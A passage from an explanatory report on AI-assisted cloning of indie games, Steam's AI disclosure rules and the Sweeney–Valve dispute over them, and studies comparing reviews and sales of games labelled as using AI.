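Zukowski thinks developers are worrying far too much. He thinks an imitation can hurt a game only if the game's art style isn't distinctive, its idea has already gone extremely viral, and other games have already explored its genre. He reckons 99% of games are safe, and still recommends early marketing and a public demo. He advises developers with a quick, funny gimmick to have a Steam page and a demo ready in case it takes off. He thinks releasing a game unannounced to hide it from copiers is worse than being copied.

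He sells courses on marketing games, so he has a reason to encourage developers to keep promoting their games. But Steam's figures support his main point. Most new games there attract hardly any players, so their developers have much more to fear from being ignored than from being copied. Needle In A Haystack Simulator also fits his description well, but ReVamp doesn't seem to.

His three conditions are probably too strict. Donut County had a distinctive look and its own story, but Voodoo still released its version first. Reporters also notice copies of famous games far more often than copies of obscure ones, so the known cases would make virality look essential even if it weren't.

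Cheaper copying should also mean that a game needs less attention before somebody copies it. In *GameRecreationBench*, computing for the best agent cost about $31 per attempt to rebuild a game. Adding Steam's $100 fee brings the total to $131, which a copier selling at $10 would recover with 19 sales, not counting their own time. Today's agents leave out most of a longer game, so cheaper copying mainly threatens short games for now. If agents improve, a game with a few thousand wishlists could become worth copying too.

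In June 2026 the makers of a viral fishing game said that "AI slop" clones had helped to promote the original, according to *Indie devs behind viral fishing game say "AI slop" clones helped* (Rowe, 2026). This is plausible, because a player who enjoys or laughs at a poor copy may look for the original, and press coverage of the copies names it. The haystack clones brought Bitdot several rounds of articles in September and October. But the fishing game's makers were speaking after their game had become famous, and a developer whose game disappeared among its copies is much less likely to be interviewed. Publicity is also worth less to a game that nobody can buy yet if a clone with almost the same name is already on sale.

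The danger from cloners is greatest for games that anyone can understand from a few seconds of video. These are also among the easiest games for a small team to make and to advertise without money. The game writer Laura Michet has wondered whether text-heavy story games might avoid some of the harm, since their value lies in the writing. But such games look dull in a screenshot, and people who watch a streamer finish one already know the story and have less reason to buy it.

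## How players respond to games labelled as using AI

Most of the haystack imitations had no AI disclosure on their Steam pages, although a reporter suspected that AI had been used to help make them. Shoppers couldn't tell whether any of the developers had used AI without disclosing it. Valve relies on developers to report their own use of AI, and since January 2026 it has asked about fewer kinds of use.

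### What developers have to disclose

In January 2024 Valve added questions about AI to the survey that developers complete before a game goes on sale. Valve's *Content Survey* divides AI material into two kinds. Pre-generated material is anything made with AI tools during development, such as a painted background. Live-generated material is created while the game runs, such as a shopkeeper's replies to what the player types. Developers who use live generation must explain how they stop it from producing anything illegal, and Valve doesn't allow live-generated sexual content in adult games. Valve said it would show much of each answer on the game's store page, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024).

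The January 2026 revision narrowed Steam's disclosure rule. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the new wording, under which efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus". Developers still have to disclose AI-made art, sound, writing and translation that players will see or hear in the game. The rule also covers marketing, the store page and material for Steam's community pages, according to 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI*.

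This matters most for vibe coding. The 2024 wording named code as AI content. Under the new wording, a game that an agent programmed from start to finish seems to need no label if people made everything the player sees and hears. A game that somebody programmed by hand needs one if it contains a single AI painting. (Itch.io's definition still includes code.)

Some developers may disclose more than they have to. The Tomb Raider remake has an AI notice, although its makers describe the finished content as "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* argues that the game didn't need the notice.

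Before a game's release, Valve's staff compare the developer's answers about AI use with the game and its store page. Valve said in November 2026 that these reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use (The Dispute Index, *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games*, 2026). Reviewers can spot visible errors, such as a hand with six fingers, but they can't reliably tell how someone made an image without such errors. Players can also report problems. Developers must ask Steam Support to change an answer after approval.

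The label also covers very different games. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorts the notices of 18,364 released games by what the developers say they used AI for. A game can appear in several rows.

| Use of AI | Share of released games with a disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| 2D images | 65.6% |
| Marketing art | 28.9% |
| Music | 17.2% |
| Translation | 17.0% |
| Code | 13.9% |
| Voices | 9.7% |
| No particular use named | 6.3% |
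| Live generation during play | 2.2% |

None of these rows measures how much AI a game contains. The figure for code is likely too low, since developers no longer have to mention using AI for it.

### Sweeney's objection

Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney argued in November 2025 that game stores should drop the AI label because "AI will be involved in nearly all future production". He also accused Valve of taking opportunities from small developers by making it easier to organise boycotts and review bombing (posting many negative reviews to sink a game), as GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney doubles down on his critique* reports. By June 2026 he was calling the label a "Scarlet Letter" that attracts "a hater community trying to kill the game", according to VGC's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam*. He thinks developers have to accept that or give up tools their competitors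 use.

Ayi Sánchez, an artist at Valve, replied to another critic of the label that removing it would be like selling food without an ingredients list, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients*. The Dispute Index reports that Mike Bithell, a developer, called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". Steam's label can be less informative than an ingredients list, since it may say only that a game contains some AI, while ingredients are usually listed from largest to smallest.

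Both companies have interests in the dispute over AI labels. Epic's store competes with Steam and showed no comparable label in November 2025, and Epic is building AI into Unreal Engine. People who work in games mostly side with Valve in principle. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 88.4% of industry workers supported disclosure, though close to half disagreed with limiting it to content that players encounter.

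Sweeney's forecast is about halfway to coming true. Developers disclosed AI use in 49.9% of October's releases, up from 1.7% in January 2024, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). But his two objections can't both fully apply at once. If nearly every game had the label, shoppers who avoided it would have almost nothing left to buy, so the label could do little harm to any one developer. It can do the most damage when many competing games don't have it, as is the case now.

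### Do labelled games get worse reviews?

The largest study, *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), covered 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. About a third were for 5,970 games with an AI disclosure. The rest were for 5,186 games that players had tagged as using procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules that a person wrote. No Man's Sky makes its planets this way. The study found a wide gap between the reviews of the two groups.

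Steam reviewers have to say whether they recommend a game. The table shows the share who did.

| Reviews counted | Games with an AI disclosure | Procedural games | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Early access (on sale while unfinished) | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Reviewer had played for at least two hours | 79.5% | 91.0% | 11.5 |

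The gap is much smaller among paid games, which matter most to a developer hoping to earn a living on Steam. These figures count reviews, not games, so a few widely disliked free games could account for much of the gap in the third row. When Bazzaz and Cooper checked the overall result by averaging within each game first, labelled games still did worse.

Procedural games set a high bar for the comparison. Players mostly choose them because they like levels that change every time, and players apply the tag themselves. They are unlikely to buy a game because an image model made its menu art. The study therefore doesn't show how labelled games compare with ordinary unlabelled ones.

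It does provide a rough test of Sweeney's "hater community". Only 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games mention AI, and about half of those recommend the game anyway. Leaving out every review that mentions AI would raise the recommendation rate for labelled games from 68.4% to about 69.3%. So reviewers who openly attack AI account for about one point of the 18-point gap. Others may mark a game down for its AI without saying so, and people who refuse to buy it can't review it.

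Bazzaz, Cooper and their colleagues also took 600 reviews that mention AI and sorted them by theme. They made 70% of the sample negative because negative reviews tend to give more detail, so the sample can't show how common each opinion is. The most frequent complaint was that AI content showed a lack of care. Some players who noticed AI art began to suspect that the music and writing were AI-generated too. Others enjoyed a game but gave it a negative review on principle, usually because they thought AI was replacing artists. A few reviewers praised AI that did something new, such as characters who can hold a conversation, and a few complained that a developer hadn't used AI to fix a bad translation.

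In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, people played short levels of Super Mario Bros. and the puzzle game Sokoban without knowing who had made them. They could barely tell AI levels from human ones, but rated levels less fun when they believed AI had made them. This suggests that believing AI made a level makes it somewhat less enjoyable, but players may also have blamed AI for levels they already found frustrating.

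### Two studies that share a list of games

Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) compared labelled games with unlabelled ones in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*. They began with 602 games and about 50,000 reviews, then kept the games with at least 30 negative reviews, which left 70 labelled games but only 19 unlabelled ones. They searched the negative reviews for words such as "AI", "ChatGPT", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy".

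These words appeared at a rate of 22.26% for labelled games and 17.20% for the others. The difference is about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +13, so the true difference could be zero. The high rate for unlabelled games also suggests that the word list catches a lot of abuse unrelated to AI, because people called games lazy long before generative AI. Some unlabelled games may also contain undisclosed AI.

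Madanamootoo and Alla compared review scores for games labelled as using AI with scores for unlabelled games. They drew 200 games at random from a list of 424 labelled releases and found review data for 86 of them. The median labelled game had 85.9% positive reviews, which is good by Steam's standards, but the median for a control group of 54 unlabelled games was 97.8%.

The 12-point gap comes from comparing ordinary labelled games with unusually well-liked unlabelled ones. Every game in the control group scored at least 80%, and most scored above 95%, whereas a fair sample of Steam games would include some bad ones. Madanamootoo and Alla acknowledge this and don't treat the gap as an effect of AI. The label might have lowered some scores, or the labelled games might have been worse, but this comparison can't separate either effect from the way the control group was chosen.

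The 85.9% covers only games with at least ten reviews, and the data miss many small and recent releases. The figure therefore describes labelled games that found an audience, which most new games on Steam don't.

The two studies aren't independent, because Madanamootoo and Alla took their lists of games from files that Wiesinger published. Wiesinger and colleagues may have ended up with only 19 unlabelled games because games that nearly everybody likes rarely collect 30 negative reviews.

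The choice of games to study can change the result more than the AI label seems to. Madanamootoo and Alla pooled all the reviews of their labelled games and found that 90.0% were positive, while Bazzaz and Cooper got 68.4% for theirs. That difference of almost 22 points is larger than the gap between labelled and other games in either study.

### What players say and what they buy

Players who answer surveys are more hostile than these scores suggest. Quantic Foundry, a games research firm, surveyed about 1,800 players in late 2025 and found that 85% had a negative view of generative AI in games, with 63% choosing the most negative answer available. The firm finds many respondents through online quizzes about gaming, so they are probably keener on games than most people who buy them.

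Yet players have bought labelled games in large numbers. Futurism's *Not Very Epic* notes that ARC Raiders carries the label because it uses AI to generate lines in the voices of hired actors. The game came out in October 2025 at $40 and sold more than 12 million copies in about three months. The voices lost it some goodwill, and the British site Eurogamer gave it two stars out of five partly because of them.

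Crimson Desert also sold millions of copies, but it is a poorer test of how players respond to AI. Soon after its release in March 2026, players noticed odd-looking paintings, and the developer apologised and said it had left AI-made art in by mistake. So many early buyers bought the game without knowing about the AI. Slotbound may be a better example, since its developer talked openly about vibe coding and players still reviewed it well.

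A game can sell well even if its AI label puts some buyers off. If one in ten possible buyers had refused to buy ARC Raiders because of its AI voices, it would have lost more than a million sales and still been one of the biggest hits of its year. People also had other reasons to buy it, such as trailers, streams and friends who were already playing. Somebody looking at an unknown $5 game has only a few screenshots and perhaps an AI notice, so the notice probably matters more.

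Small losses can also grow, because a new game that loses early buyers may become less visible on Steam. This makes Sweeney's worry about small developers more convincing than the success of the big games suggests. The analyst's estimate of "AI stigma" in review counts also supports his worry, although it is hard to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the games themselves.

### Does the label help players choose?

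In Haro's census of Steam, AI games reached 100 reviews at about 55% of the rate of other games. Suppose that 10% of unlabelled games get that far, and so 5.5% of labelled ones do. (The 10% is invented.) If 420 of every 1,000 new games have the label, the store looks like this:

| | Games | Reach 100 reviews | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the label | 580 | 58 | 10% |
| With the label | 420 | 23 | 5.5% |
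| All games | 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% |

A player who picks at random would need to try about 12 games to find one of these modest successes. Hiding every labelled game cuts that only to 10, and it removes two-fifths of the store, including 23 of the 81 successes. Reading a few reviews would help far more.

The label is much more useful to people who object to AI on principle, because they want to know if even an excellent game contains a single AI-generated painting. They have had to use tools from outside Steam to filter out AI games. In July 2025 Steam offered no way to hide these games, but SteamDB had added one, according to VGC's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). In June 2026 a developer released a tool that makes the notices on Steam more prominent and hides AI games in search results, as GamesRadar+'s *As Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney blasts Valve over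 Steam AI disclosures* reports. The notices aren't completely reliable, because some developers don't disclose their use of AI.

A more detailed label would help both groups. Bazzaz and Cooper want developers to say which parts AI made, what people did to those parts afterwards and why the developer used AI. Valve could cover some of this with a few tick boxes, which would let players hide games with AI art but keep those with AI translation. Answers about how much of a game is AI-made would be harder to police, since the people who generate whole games have the most reason to understate it.

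Some developers would still have a reason to be honest about using AI. Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who found that people trust someone less after that person admits to using AI, but trust them even less if somebody else exposes it. Some Steam reviewers do check what developers say about their use of AI. One used archived web pages to check whether a developer had always been open about it, as the developer claimed. Another read that a game used AI only for "reference and inspiration" and then found hands with three fingers.
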